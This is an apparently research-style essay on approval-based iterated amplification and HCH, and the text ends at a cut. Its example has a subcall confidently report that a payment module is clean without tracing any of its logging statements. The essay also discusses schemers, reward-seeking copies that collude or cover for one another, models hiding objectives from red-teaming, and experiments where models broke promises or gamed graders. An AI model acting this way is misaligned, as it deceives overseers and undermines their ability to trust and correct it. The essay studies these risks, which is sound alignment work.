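# Approval-seeking subcalls in iterated amplification and HCH

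## Iterated amplification, HCH and the role of approval

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for any one person to answer, or even to grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question. Developers train a new model on that answer, then repeat the cycle with the new model. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who published the main paper on the method while at OpenAI, worked out the underlying ideas in essays from 2014 onwards. HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is the ideal version of the method, an unlimited tree of people, each of whom can consult further people.

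Developers using this method can train the new model either to copy the combined answer or to produce answers that the person, with the old model's help, rates highly. The best-known safety argument concerns copying, but several of the practical reasons for pursuing the method favour ratings.

### Answers that nobody can check

Any training method needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts these signals by their source. A program can score a game of Go. A person can label an image, or watch a car and judge whether it drives well. But no person can take in enough of a national economy or a large computer network to tell whether an agent is managing it properly, and the paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting for results helps little, since judging an economic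 policy by the growth that follows takes years.

Developers in this position tend to fall back on a proxy that is easy to measure and usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. They warn that an agent trained hard on it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The warning also applies to the approval form of amplification, because it too trains on a person's rating. It can do better only if the person is better equipped to give that rating.

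Amplification equips that person by splitting the task. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), an OpenAI blog post on the same work, assumes that someone who cannot do the whole task can still identify its smaller parts and can do the very smallest parts outright. For example, defending a collection of servers and routers breaks down into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After enough splitting, someone only has to decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

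### One round of training

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, H reads a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁, and M returns an answer A₁. H reads A₁, writes Q₂, and continues up to a fixed number k of subquestions, then writes the final answer A. Each use of the model on one subquestion is a subcall.

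The developers then train M on the pair (Q, A) to produce A from Q alone, without subquestions. This half of the round is called distillation. Amp(M) answers better than M but more slowly, because it needs a person and several subcalls, and distillation compresses its behaviour into a single fast model.

At the start, M answers at random, so H might as well ignore it. H can still answer some easy questions unaided, and M learns to answer those. With M's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, which M learns in turn, so M's training target stays modestly ahead of what M can already do. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because the new model still has something to learn from if ten copies of the current model together do 10% better than one copy alone. H also doesn't have to read all of a hundred-page design document to answer a question about it. H can look at small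 portions and pass on subquestions that depend on even smaller ones.

Because human time is the main constraint, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then generates the training data. Hubinger similarly uses M in place of H some of the time. The "human" in Amp(M) is therefore often a model imitating a human.

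Nothing outside this loop grades A. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the combined answer as the user's guess, which is then used in training as an approximation of the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues say that what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H combines the subanswers. A subanswer that misleads H therefore also changes the training target, and the next model learns the mistake as though it were correct.

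### The ideal limit

If the copying works perfectly in every round, M behaves like H consulting M, the M that H consults also behaves like H consulting M, and so on until only people remain in the tree. Christiano defined this tree in 2016, before the paper, in a post that is now on LessWrong under his username. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Hubinger says that reaching this limit would take an infinitely large model, infinite data and infinite training time. Real systems can at best approximate it.

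Whether the recursion ends depends on Hugh. If he forwards each question unchanged, it continues forever without producing an answer. As the commenter Vaniver explained under the post, Hugh has to answer the questions he can and split only those he cannot. Another commenter, cousin_it, worried about an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would make HCH stable but useless. Christiano granted that the definition allows several solutions when the recursion does not end, and that ruling out a bad one takes separate work.

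The same commenter asked what a finite tree could do if it had ten levels and each person could make ten queries and think for one day. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of one person's thinking. Christiano estimated that at least a somewhat strengthened version could make progress roughly comparable to going from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic.

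The safety case for HCH rests mostly on what it is made of. Hubinger argues that because the limit consists entirely of humans, whom developers can choose and instruct, developers should be able to ensure that all the optimization comes from those humans too. He grants that people in the tree might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, but we can still reason about the tree one person at a time.

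### Copying and approval as training signals

The overseer is whoever judges answers during training, and an amplified overseer does so with the help of subcalls. In imitative amplification, H and M write an answer together, and the new model is trained to imitate it. In approval-based amplification, the new model answers first, and H then scores the answer with M's help. This score, called the approval, is the reward.

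| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What H produces with M's help | An answer to Q | A score for the new model's answer to Q |
| What training favours | Closeness to H's answer | A high score |
| An answer better than H could write | Loses, because it differs | Wins if H recognizes its merit |
| A wrong answer that looks better than the right one | Loses if H would have answered correctly | Wins |

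The two signals can coincide. Hubinger points out that approval training could lead back to HCH if H settles on an answer before seeing the model's and scores the model's answer only by how close it is to H's own. He argues that approval training generally converges to a different tree.

The 2018 experiments trained the model to copy the amplified system's answers, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would instead use approval, learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the model to maximize it. People are often better at recognizing a good idea than at producing one, which would make approval the more informative signal. Copying also becomes a problem once the amplified human is more capable than the model, because the model's closest imitation of an answer it can't produce may be worse than a simpler answer it could have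 given.

In the HCH post, paulfchristiano defines max-HCH, an approval-based counterpart to HCH, as the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCH. His intuition was that max-HCH can probably match the capability of its underlying algorithm, but that the version built from predictions of the human probably cannot. He was unsure whether either would keep reflecting the human's judgment. A more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable, and he left open whether a prudent person could make it both safe and capable.

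### Why Christiano wanted approval

Approval entered this line of work as a safety measure. Christiano's essay sequence *Iterated Amplification* (2018) puts approval-directed agents first among the basic intuitions, before HCH and the training scheme. He wanted an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their consequences and, if given a slightly wrong goal, have reason to hide the problem from their users.

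An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. Christiano again calls the overseer Hugh, and he calls the agent Arthur. Hugh only has to evaluate Arthur's next action, not the whole future of the world. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves listlessly rather than energetically pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and Hugh will probably notice this. When something unforeseen comes up, Hugh's opinion at that point determines what Arthur does, so the designers have locked in very little.

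Corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction and respect its own limits, also seems to require little capability. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent deciding whether to take the user's brain apart for the information inside it. Even a modestly capable agent can predict that the user would object.

The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can perform. Hugh therefore needs to be very capable, and Christiano proposed to achieve this by letting him consult copies of Arthur while rating Arthur. With that help, Hugh is already an amplified overseer, so amplification grew out of approval at least as much as out of imitation. A defence of amplification that simply sets approval aside gives up one of the scheme's original motives. Christiano also recognized that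 Hugh may rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that an agent that maximizes Hugh's ratings may find such an action.

### "Does this program leak user data?"

Suppose the question is "Does this program leak user data?" and the program is too long for one person to read. The top call splits the question into ten, one for each route by which data could get out, such as network requests, log files and crash reports. Each of those ten calls splits its question into ten more, perhaps one for each module of the program. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 calls, the first three levels of the ten-way tree that cousin_it asked about.

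In this example, a copy of the model does all the work at every node, including splitting questions and combining answers. In training, each round of amplification goes only one level deep, and the question tree builds up over the rounds because each model learns from answers that an earlier model helped produce. The example lays out all 111 calls at once to make a single error easier to follow.

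One of the hundred calls at the bottom gets the question "Does the payment module write user data to the log?" A conscientious programmer would find every logging statement in the module and trace what goes into it. The subcall returns, "No leak. All 14 logging statements in this module mask user fields before writing." The answer is specific and confident, and it has the form of a good one, but the model has produced the kind of report that overseers have approved in the past without tracing any of the statements.

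The report may be true, since most modules do not leak. But if the payment module logs card numbers, the call above it receives ten clean reports and concludes that the log files are safe. The top call receives ten such conclusions and answers that the program does not leak. The other 110 calls may all have handled their inputs correctly.

An overseer who opened the module would catch this, but the subcalls were supposed to spare the overseer from opening every module. The natural shortcut is to ask further subcalls whether the report is sound, and those come from the same model with the same training.

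Christiano and colleagues argue that a team of model copies has an advantage over a team of people because the copies are all trained only to solve the problem at hand, so nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. The safety argument for HCH makes a similar assumption about people, that Hugh, at each node, tries to answer the question well. Approval training instead rewards each of the 111 nodes for being approved of, which is slightly different, and in the payment module that difference determines the answer. This raises the question of how much of the safety argument still holds when each node seeks approval.

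## What an approval-seeking subcall is trying to achieve

A model that tries to answer correctly could have written the clean report on the payment module by mistake. A model that seeks approval could have written it because reports like it score well. A schemer, which behaves well in training to serve a goal beyond the training episode, could have written it so that the leak would survive. Approval training doesn't favour the first of these models over the other two.

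### One training record, three models

If the overseer opens the payment module and checks every logging statement, all three models trace the 14 statements, and the developers see three accurate reports with high scores. The model that tries to answer correctly traces the statements to find out what they do. The approval-seeking model traces them because this overseer would catch a report written without doing so. The schemer traces them because a low score might lead to training that changes its goal.

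*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) explains why the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong target may fail here. Developers normally add training cases in which the wrong target and the right one lead to different answers. But an approval-seeking model's target is the score itself, so it gives the correct answer wherever the overseer rewards the correct answer, and training has nothing to penalize.

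The difference shows once the overseer stops checking. The model that tries to answer correctly still traces the statements, while the approval-seeking model traces them only as much as the report needs to pass. The schemer's behaviour depends on its goal, and it may do careful work for a long time to stay trusted.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an experiment called an honest test that could distinguish the last two. Developers put the model in an isolated container, tell it truthfully that it controls its own training process there, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current score should do so, even if it knows that the developers may then refuse to deploy it. A schemer should decline because it has a future to protect. The test depends on the model believing what the developers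 tell it, and a model trained against such tests may learn not to believe them.

### Why no long-term goal is needed

In the data-leak example, the harm occurs as soon as the log-files call accepts the payment report. The subcall only has to prefer the report that scores higher. It doesn't need a goal of causing the leak, a plan, or any awareness that it is part of a tree. Evidence that a model has no long-term goals would therefore reduce concern about scheming but would do little to rule out this failure.

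Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "Potemkin work" for work that is good only in ways that are easy to check. It predicts that such work will hurt safety research more than capabilities research, where people can run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score goes up. Amplification is meant for questions nobody can check directly, so it is vulnerable to this problem.

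Redwood Research considers these models safer than schemers in other respects, because developers can often satisfy them easily, their copies don't share a goal, and they tend to misbehave visibly at first. Its *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a drive to score well on the current task, to absorb training pressure that might otherwise produce something worse. That is a reasonable trade if the main worry is a model that seizes power, but it is less attractive inside a question tree, where that drive is enough to produce the false report.

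### Where an episode ends inside a question tree

"Approval on the current episode" is ambiguous when 111 calls contribute to one answer. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, so an episode need not match a single transcript. If developers score a model's work and then separately score its review of that work, the work and the review are two episodes. If they give many transcripts one shared score, those transcripts are one episode. Developers therefore determine the size of an episode when they decide which answers a score should reinforce.

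In the basic form of approval-based amplification, each score covers one answer, so an episode consists of a single answer. The subcalls that help with the scoring are not scored themselves in that step, and they receive scores only if the developers train them on their own questions at another time.

A subcall in a finished tree may never get a score. Redwood Research thinks a reward-seeking model could well act as though it were in training anyway, because a model that slacks off whenever it wrongly believes training has ended will score worse than one that never slacks off. The payment subcall would then write whatever report would earn the most approval if someone were scoring it.

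To save overseer time, developers could also score fewer answers and let one score reinforce many calls. Three versions of the data-leak example show how much difference this makes.

An approval-seeking subcall may be trying to get **approval of its own answer**. Suppose each of the 111 answers gets its own score. The payment subcall then writes the report that its rater will like. If the rater usually spot-checks two or three logging statements, the subcall traces the ones most likely to be checked. Its score doesn't depend on whether the log-files call above it reaches the right conclusion.

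The log-files call might ask another copy whether the payment report is sound. This checker gets its own score, so it gains nothing by protecting the first copy. If the overseer rewards checkers for finding real faults, a checker that notices nobody traced the statements will say so. Redwood Research says one reward-seeking copy would happily "rat out" another. Debate, a related scheme in which two models argue before a judge, also relies on rivalry between players that each maximize their own reward.

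However, the checker is also seeking approval rather than truth. If the overseer can't tell a thorough check from one that only looks thorough, the checker writes the latter. If overseers tend to be impressed by checkers that find something, it may invent a fault. Two copies can therefore mislead the log-files call even if neither has any reason to help the other.

**Approval of the parent's answer.** Suppose instead that the score for "the log files are safe" reinforces the log-files call and the ten module calls beneath it. These 11 calls now share an interest in that answer scoring well. If overseers prefer conclusions that leave no questions open, a module call that finds something odd has a reason to leave it out, and a checker inside the group has a reason to let the omission pass. A copy working on network requests belongs to a different group and would gain nothing from helping them.

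This arrangement can also improve the work. For example, the payment module might write card numbers to a buffer that a second module later logs. A subcall scored only on its own narrow answer could truthfully report that the payment module writes nothing to the log and stop there. A subcall scored on the parent's answer has a reason to mention the buffer, provided that the overseer would catch a mistake in that answer. If the overseer might run the program with a test card number and search the logs for it, all 11 calls would have a reason to find the leak.

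**Approval of the root answer.** If one score for the root answer, "the program does not leak user data", reinforces the whole tree, all 111 calls seek approval for that same answer. Redwood calls actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing "terminal allies". Each call here has 110 other allies, whereas a call scored on its own answer has none. If a confident "no leak" usually scores best, finding a leak in any module is bad for all 111 calls.

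The root answer is also the one the overseer most needs help scoring. If the helpers' reward comes from the same score, they have an incentive to praise the answer. Giving them their own scores would remove that incentive but not the problem of plausible checks.

So copies have the strongest reason to help one another mislead when they seek approval of the root answer, and the weakest when each seeks approval of its own answer. A shared interest doesn't guarantee that they will act together, since the payment subcall sees only its own question and has to guess what the others are doing. But because they are copies of one model, they may well make the same guess without communicating. Selfish copies can also sometimes make deals. Redwood worries that a copy which expects to gain control of the reward could promise the others a share, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so. An ordinary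 question about a program gives copies few opportunities to make such a deal.

### Other targets that fit the same training

Approval-seeking models belong to a wider family that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research named "fitness-seekers". These models want to be selected by training, or want something causally close to selection, such as a high score. A schemer instead wants to be selected so that it can later pursue another goal. Mallen argues that training could favour fitness-seekers because a schemer must also carry the reasoning "score well now, for the sake of my other goal". If the second half of that reasoning is never used in training, the model may lose it. He also allows for a model with no single aim, only narrower habits that happen to score well.

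One member of the family cares about a single action and not the whole episode. In reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model tries things and rewards strengthen whatever worked, the basic algorithms strengthen the action at time t in proportion to its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive later. A return-on-the-action seeker tries to make Gₜ large for the action it is taking now.

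Seeking return on the action gives the calls in a tree separate goals only if different actions earn different returns. Language-model training usually gives one reward at the end of the episode, so every action has the same return, and a return-on-the-action seeker behaves exactly like a model that seeks reward for the episode. If the root score reinforces all 111 calls equally, even a perfectly selfish call seeks approval for the root answer. Developers would have to deliberately choose a reward design that narrows what each call seeks.

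Influence-seekers, another member of the family, are harder to turn against each other. An influence-seeker wants the developers to keep using it, and will give up reward now for that. If asked to check the payment report, it might reason that exposing a failure could lead the developers to withdraw the model, including this copy. It would then cover for the other copy even though each answer is scored separately. Mallen warns that developers who keep training against visible reward-seeking may end up with models like this, because the visible kind is the easiest to remove.

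A reward-seeking model might also take "my reward" to mean reward for every copy of itself, on every episode. There are decent arguments that training would produce this. Much of the text a model learns from treats an AI as a single entity with one name, and training the model to have a consistent character reinforces this. If episodes never affect one another, a model that wants reward for all its copies behaves the same as one that wants reward only for the current episode, so training can't select between them.

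Training may favor the narrower aim when episodes affect one another. A copy that shields a sibling's bad report scores lower on its own check, and training weakens whatever led it to do so. The two aims are so similar that a small adjustment might turn the wider aim into the narrower one. Approval-based amplification could apply this pressure often if developers train the model to check other copies' answers and score each check separately. But a capable model might respond by acting selfishly during training while keeping its wider aim, which would effectively make it a schemer.

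On argument alone, then, the narrower aim seems somewhat likelier, though not by enough to rely on.

### Evidence that models follow the grader

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that every model they tested exploited flaws in its task specification in most of eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Cheating rates vary widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety.

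These rates measure behaviour but don't establish the motive behind it. A coding model may have learned a habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader at all. A low rate doesn't rule out approval-seeking either, because an approval-seeking model won't cheat if it expects to lose marks for it.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested motive more directly in July 2026. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They instilled each belief by training the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treated the belief as fact. They avoided putting the claim in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

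If the model had been given only one new belief, its response would have been ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing more of them may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In a pilot, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and switched to using comprehensions.

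The researchers therefore trained two copies on opposite stories. In one, the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences swap. If R is how often the model's code shows f, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.

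They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew in the grader's favour from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general. The grader's advantage clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

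The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped the two preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents was close to 87%, so the drop to 9% came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

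Training a model to cheat had a comparable effect. Redwood supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also did not give the expected result on one of the three models that the researchers built to validate it. A model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations, which the researchers attribute to that model rather than the measure.

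Two further limits matter more for amplification. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, so the gap they measure cannot distinguish an approval-seeking model from a schemer. They also didn't vary which answers shared a score. The results support the claim that training can make a model follow its grader, but they don't show whether a subcall would pursue approval of its own answer, its parent's answer or the root's answer.

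An earlier experiment shows that such an aim can extend to behaviours a model has never practised. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, which score answers during training, favour 52 particular behaviours, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others too, although nothing connected the 52 behaviours except its knowledge that they scored well. When Anthropic repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, the new model hid its objective from automated red-teaming, in which another program probes a model for bad behaviour. In both cases the researchers created the aim deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often it arises by accident.

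A model may also pursue this aim only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude that Anthropic trained on the worst training environments it could find. It cheated freely on benchmark-style tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. However, it helped with requests it normally refused when the prompt mentioned grading and the grader was visible. An ordinary conversation might therefore reveal little about how a model behaves as a subcall, since approval training teaches it that an overseer may score any answer it gives.

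## What the question tree converges to under approval training

Under perfect approval training, every subcall would give the answer its overseer would score highest. Hubinger argues that the resulting tree would consist of people interspersed with models that maximize approval, unlike HCH, the tree of people that perfect copying produces. The alignment researcher William Saunders had already argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (posted as William_S, 2019) that the two methods can produce the same result, because the person whom the model copies may also look for the answer that would score highest. If Hubinger is right, the safety argument for HCH doesn't carry over to approval training, and if Saunders is right, it may not fully cover copying either.

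### Two fixed points

Training settles when another round would change nothing, a state that mathematicians call a fixed point. In imitative amplification, the fixed point satisfies

M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q).

M answers every question Q as the person H would answer it with M's help. If we repeatedly replace the M that helps H with "H with M's help", only people remain, and the result is HCH.

For approval-based amplification, let s(A, Q; M) be the score that H, with M's help, gives to answer A to question Q. The fixed point is then

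M(Q) = argmax_A s(A, Q; M),

where argmax_A picks out the answer A with the highest score. Replacement never removes the model here. If we put the right-hand side in place of the M that helps H, H gets help from something that picks the highest-scoring answer, and beneath it sits another overseer with another such helper. Hubinger reaches the same tree by following training over time. The newest model maximizes the approval of H helped by the previous model, which maximized the approval of H helped by the one before, so each model answers to a different subtree.

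In the data-leak example, an overseer might ask a helper whether the payment report is sound. The helper gives the reply its own overseer would rate highest, and that overseer also relies on approval-seeking helpers. The chain ends only at questions easy enough for H to judge alone.

In HCH, H has to write a good answer when the helpers are honest, but in the approval tree, H has to rank a good answer above every possible alternative, including ones that no person would think of. If H manages this on the easiest questions, the models that answer them will be reliable, and H can use their help to judge slightly harder questions. The same reasoning applies to each higher level of the tree until H ranks a false answer first, because H then has to judge the levels above with unreliable help.

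Ordinary approval-based amplification puts an approval-seeker at every level of the tree, so the tree differs from a single model that maximizes the approval of HCH. Developers could try to build such a model by first training one model to copy HCH, then keeping it fixed and using it as the judge for a second model. Only the second model would seek approval, and everything that helped to judge it would be imitating a person.

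Hubinger also expects approval training to have side effects on oversight. Because it rewards M for fooling H, M may become more inclined to hide facts from H or obscure its own workings when H inspects them. He acknowledges that oversight could instead improve, since training M to give more helpful information might make H a better inspector.

### Outer aligned at optimum

Hubinger compares training signals by looking at the models that do perfectly on them. He calls a signal outer aligned at optimum if every model with the lowest possible loss, the measure of error in training, is at least trying to do what its developers want. In symbols, if L is the loss, the condition covers every model M* for which

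L(M*) = min_M L(M).

The word "trying" allows honest mistakes. HCH could still meet the condition if people in it misread a program and wrongly reported that it was safe.

No real model will reach the lowest possible loss. The optimum still matters because developers keep training stronger models on the same signals, and a signal that works for a weak model can fail when a stronger one optimizes it further. If developers would want the model that reaches the optimum, further optimization is less likely to end badly. A model can still go wrong short of the optimum, for instance by learning something that only resembles the target.

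Taken literally, the condition may be impossible to meet. For any model with perfect loss, we can imagine a second model that breaks into the computer it runs on and then gives exactly the same answers. If the loss depends only on answers, the second model also has perfect loss, so no such training signal meets the condition. The obvious fix is to count everything the model does to the outside world, including the break-in, as part of its output.

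With that repair, imitative amplification arguably passes, because we know that its optimum is HCH and can reason about the people in it. For approval-based amplification, developers would have to reason about arbitrary approval-maximizing models at every level. Hubinger thinks it would be very hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, especially since the models may game the approval signal. He gives reasons to doubt that anyone could show the tree to be safe, but he hasn't proved that it is unsafe.

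H can make the two trees match by scoring answers only on how close they are to H's own. Hubinger uses this scoring rule in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post on which problems each scheme could solve at its optimum. He assumes that H can do any computation that takes polynomial time in the length of the question. H then carries out one step of a long computation and hands the rest to M. If people can send one another only messages of limited length, the tree can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long they take. Approval-based amplification matches this because H scores by closeness. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extended the result for HCH with limited messages to problems that take exponential time.

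An overseer can, in principle, make approval training converge to correct answers on very hard problems. But the proof doesn't cover an overseer who rewards whichever answer seems best, and allowing that was the reason to use approval. Scoring by closeness may also fail in practice, because H still has to read the model's answer, and a persuasive answer could change H's mind about what counts as close.

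A commenter under the 2020 post objected that, for both trees, the optimal models in the proofs solve problems that probably no physical machine can solve, so safety arguments about those models may not apply to anything developers can build. Another commenter compared the proofs to convergence theorems in reinforcement learning. Practitioners never meet the conditions of those theorems, but they still trust an algorithm more if it has one.

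### When the person being copied can search

Saunders compared the two methods by writing each as an update rule, the step that training repeats. In these rules, M₁ is the current model and M₂ is the stronger system formed by many copies of M₁. Y is a question, D is the set of possible answers, and X* is the best answer found so far.

His imitation rule works as follows:

1. M₁ answers Y, and its answer becomes the first X*.
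2. The system draws another answer X from D and asks M₂, "How good is answer X to Y?"
3. If X scores higher than X*, it replaces X*.
4. After a set number of draws, training adjusts the model to make X* more probable.

His second rule is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. M₁ produces an answer X, M₂ scores it, and training changes the model's parameters by

M₂("How good is answer X to Y?") × ∇log p(X).

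Here p(X) is the probability that the model gives answer X, and ∇log p(X) is the change in parameters that raises log p(X) fastest. A high score therefore pushes the model towards X more strongly than a low score does.

With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both rules converge on the answer that M₂ scores highest. The imitation rule does so because enough draws eventually cover all of D. REINFORCE does so because the model can raise its average score as long as it assigns any probability to a lower-scoring answer.

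Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, who both write on alignment, objected in comments on the post that the first rule isn't imitation. Shah pointed out that if you replace M₂'s score with the points in a video game, the rule becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that uses random search. To imitate M₂, developers would let M₂ answer many questions and train M on the resulting question-answer pairs. Wei Dai added that if M₂ searches only a few answers out of caution, an imitator should reproduce what that limited search finds.

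Saunders replied that he meant a version in which the imitated human may do anything, including search every possible answer for the one that scores highest. Developers could tell people to run only limited searches, but this might make the system less capable, and someone would have to work out which limited searches are safe.

Wei Dai and Shah seem right that the first rule is misnamed, but Saunders's reply weakens the claim that HCH is safe because it consists of people. A person who searches for the most approved answer brings approval-maximization into the tree, and a faithful imitator will copy the result. Hubinger's argument therefore holds only if H follows instructions that rule out such searches.

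The danger of searching over possible answers depends on the question. Tracing 14 logging statements takes patience but no such search. Finding an input that would make the program leak data does require search, and H might try thousands of inputs. That search is fairly harmless, because H can run the program and see whether data comes out. Searching for the most convincing argument that the program is safe is much more dangerous, because the only test is whether someone finds it convincing.

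Saunders was most optimistic about mixing imitation with approval training. In one of his examples, a system learns by imitation to judge how good an action is in an Atari game. As part of that judgment, it asks, "What is the most useful information to provide about the consequences of this action?" It learns to answer this subquestion by maximizing a score for usefulness. The system therefore copies how a person judges, but its evidence comes from a model that maximizes approval. Even one approval-trained subquestion can undo much of the benefit of imitation if the judgment relies on its answer.

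### Sampling until an exploit turns up

Wei Dai's other objection was that training would amplify a weakness in M₂. Suppose some answer X gets a high score without being good. If training runs long enough, it will eventually sample X. The update makes X more probable, so training samples it more often, until M gives X nearly every time. Saunders agreed and said the problem also affects his imitation rule.

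A simple example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that one sampled answer in 10,000 is an exploit, and that it outscores every honest answer. If the system draws n answers and keeps the best, it keeps an exploit whenever the draws include at least one. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the best-scoring one is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
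| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The overseer makes the same rare mistake in every row, but with more search, answers that exploit it become the usual result. Improving the honest answers helps only if the overseer scores them higher than the answers that exploit the mistake.

Reinforcement learning adds a feedback effect that picking the best of n lacks. In a simplified model with only two possible answers, let p be the probability of the exploit and let s_e and s_h be the scores of the exploit and the honest answer. If training adjusts the log-odds of the exploit, log(p/(1 − p)), the average push on them is

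p(1 − p)(s_e − s_h).

With p at 1/10,000 and a score difference of 0.2, the push is about 0.00002. When p reaches one half, the push is 0.05, which is 2,500 times stronger. Developers might see almost nothing for most of a training run and then see the exploit take over quickly, so a clean result from a short trial run isn't very reassuring.

Saunders hoped that the overseer could get stricter as training went on. If M₂ uses more computing power to evaluate each new answer as the number of samples grows, it might never accept an exploit. This requires every exploit to have some finite amount of computing power beyond which M₂ always rejects it. Christiano had described similar ways to strengthen the human rater, Hugh, in *Approval directed agents*. Hugh can use powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a great deal of time, and developers can add to these resources as the agent improves.

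The example shows how fast the overseer would have to improve. With 10,000 samples and an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000, we expect one exploit to get through. If the next stage of training takes 100,000 samples, the rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000 to keep the expected number at one. The expected total over all future stages stays bounded only if the rate falls by more than a factor of ten each time the number of samples grows tenfold. A factor of 20 would be enough, because the expected numbers would then be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2.

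M₂ might manage this for a while, but much of its extra ability to evaluate answers would come from more subcalls. If those subcalls have learned the same exploit, adding more of them may not lower the rate at all. Saunders also hoped that M₂ could avoid accepting a bad answer by rejecting many plausible ones, though this would reject some good ones too. He described both hopes as IOUs, meaning arguments that someone still had to supply. Wei Dai suggested quantilizing, or choosing at random among high-scoring answers rather than always taking the top one.

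Christiano doubted that developers could avoid the problem by avoiding reinforcement learning. Searching for the action with the highest score is useful enough that a competitive system will have reason to do it after training too, so the overseer's weaknesses need fixing with or without reinforcement learning. However, a search that the overseer runs may be safer than one built into training, because the overseer knows what the search is for and can decide how many candidates to try and which to avoid, while a training algorithm applies the same rule everywhere.

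An early experiment with small language models illustrates the basic effect. A researcher had a weak model write many solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and trained a classifier to tell reasoning that led to correct answers from reasoning that didn't. On new problems, the researcher picked the solution the classifier rated highest out of n solutions and checked its final answer. As n grew, the share of correct answers often rose at first and then fell.

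The researcher also tried a scorer with a small bias towards bad reasoning:

(1 − ε)R_weak − εR_strong,

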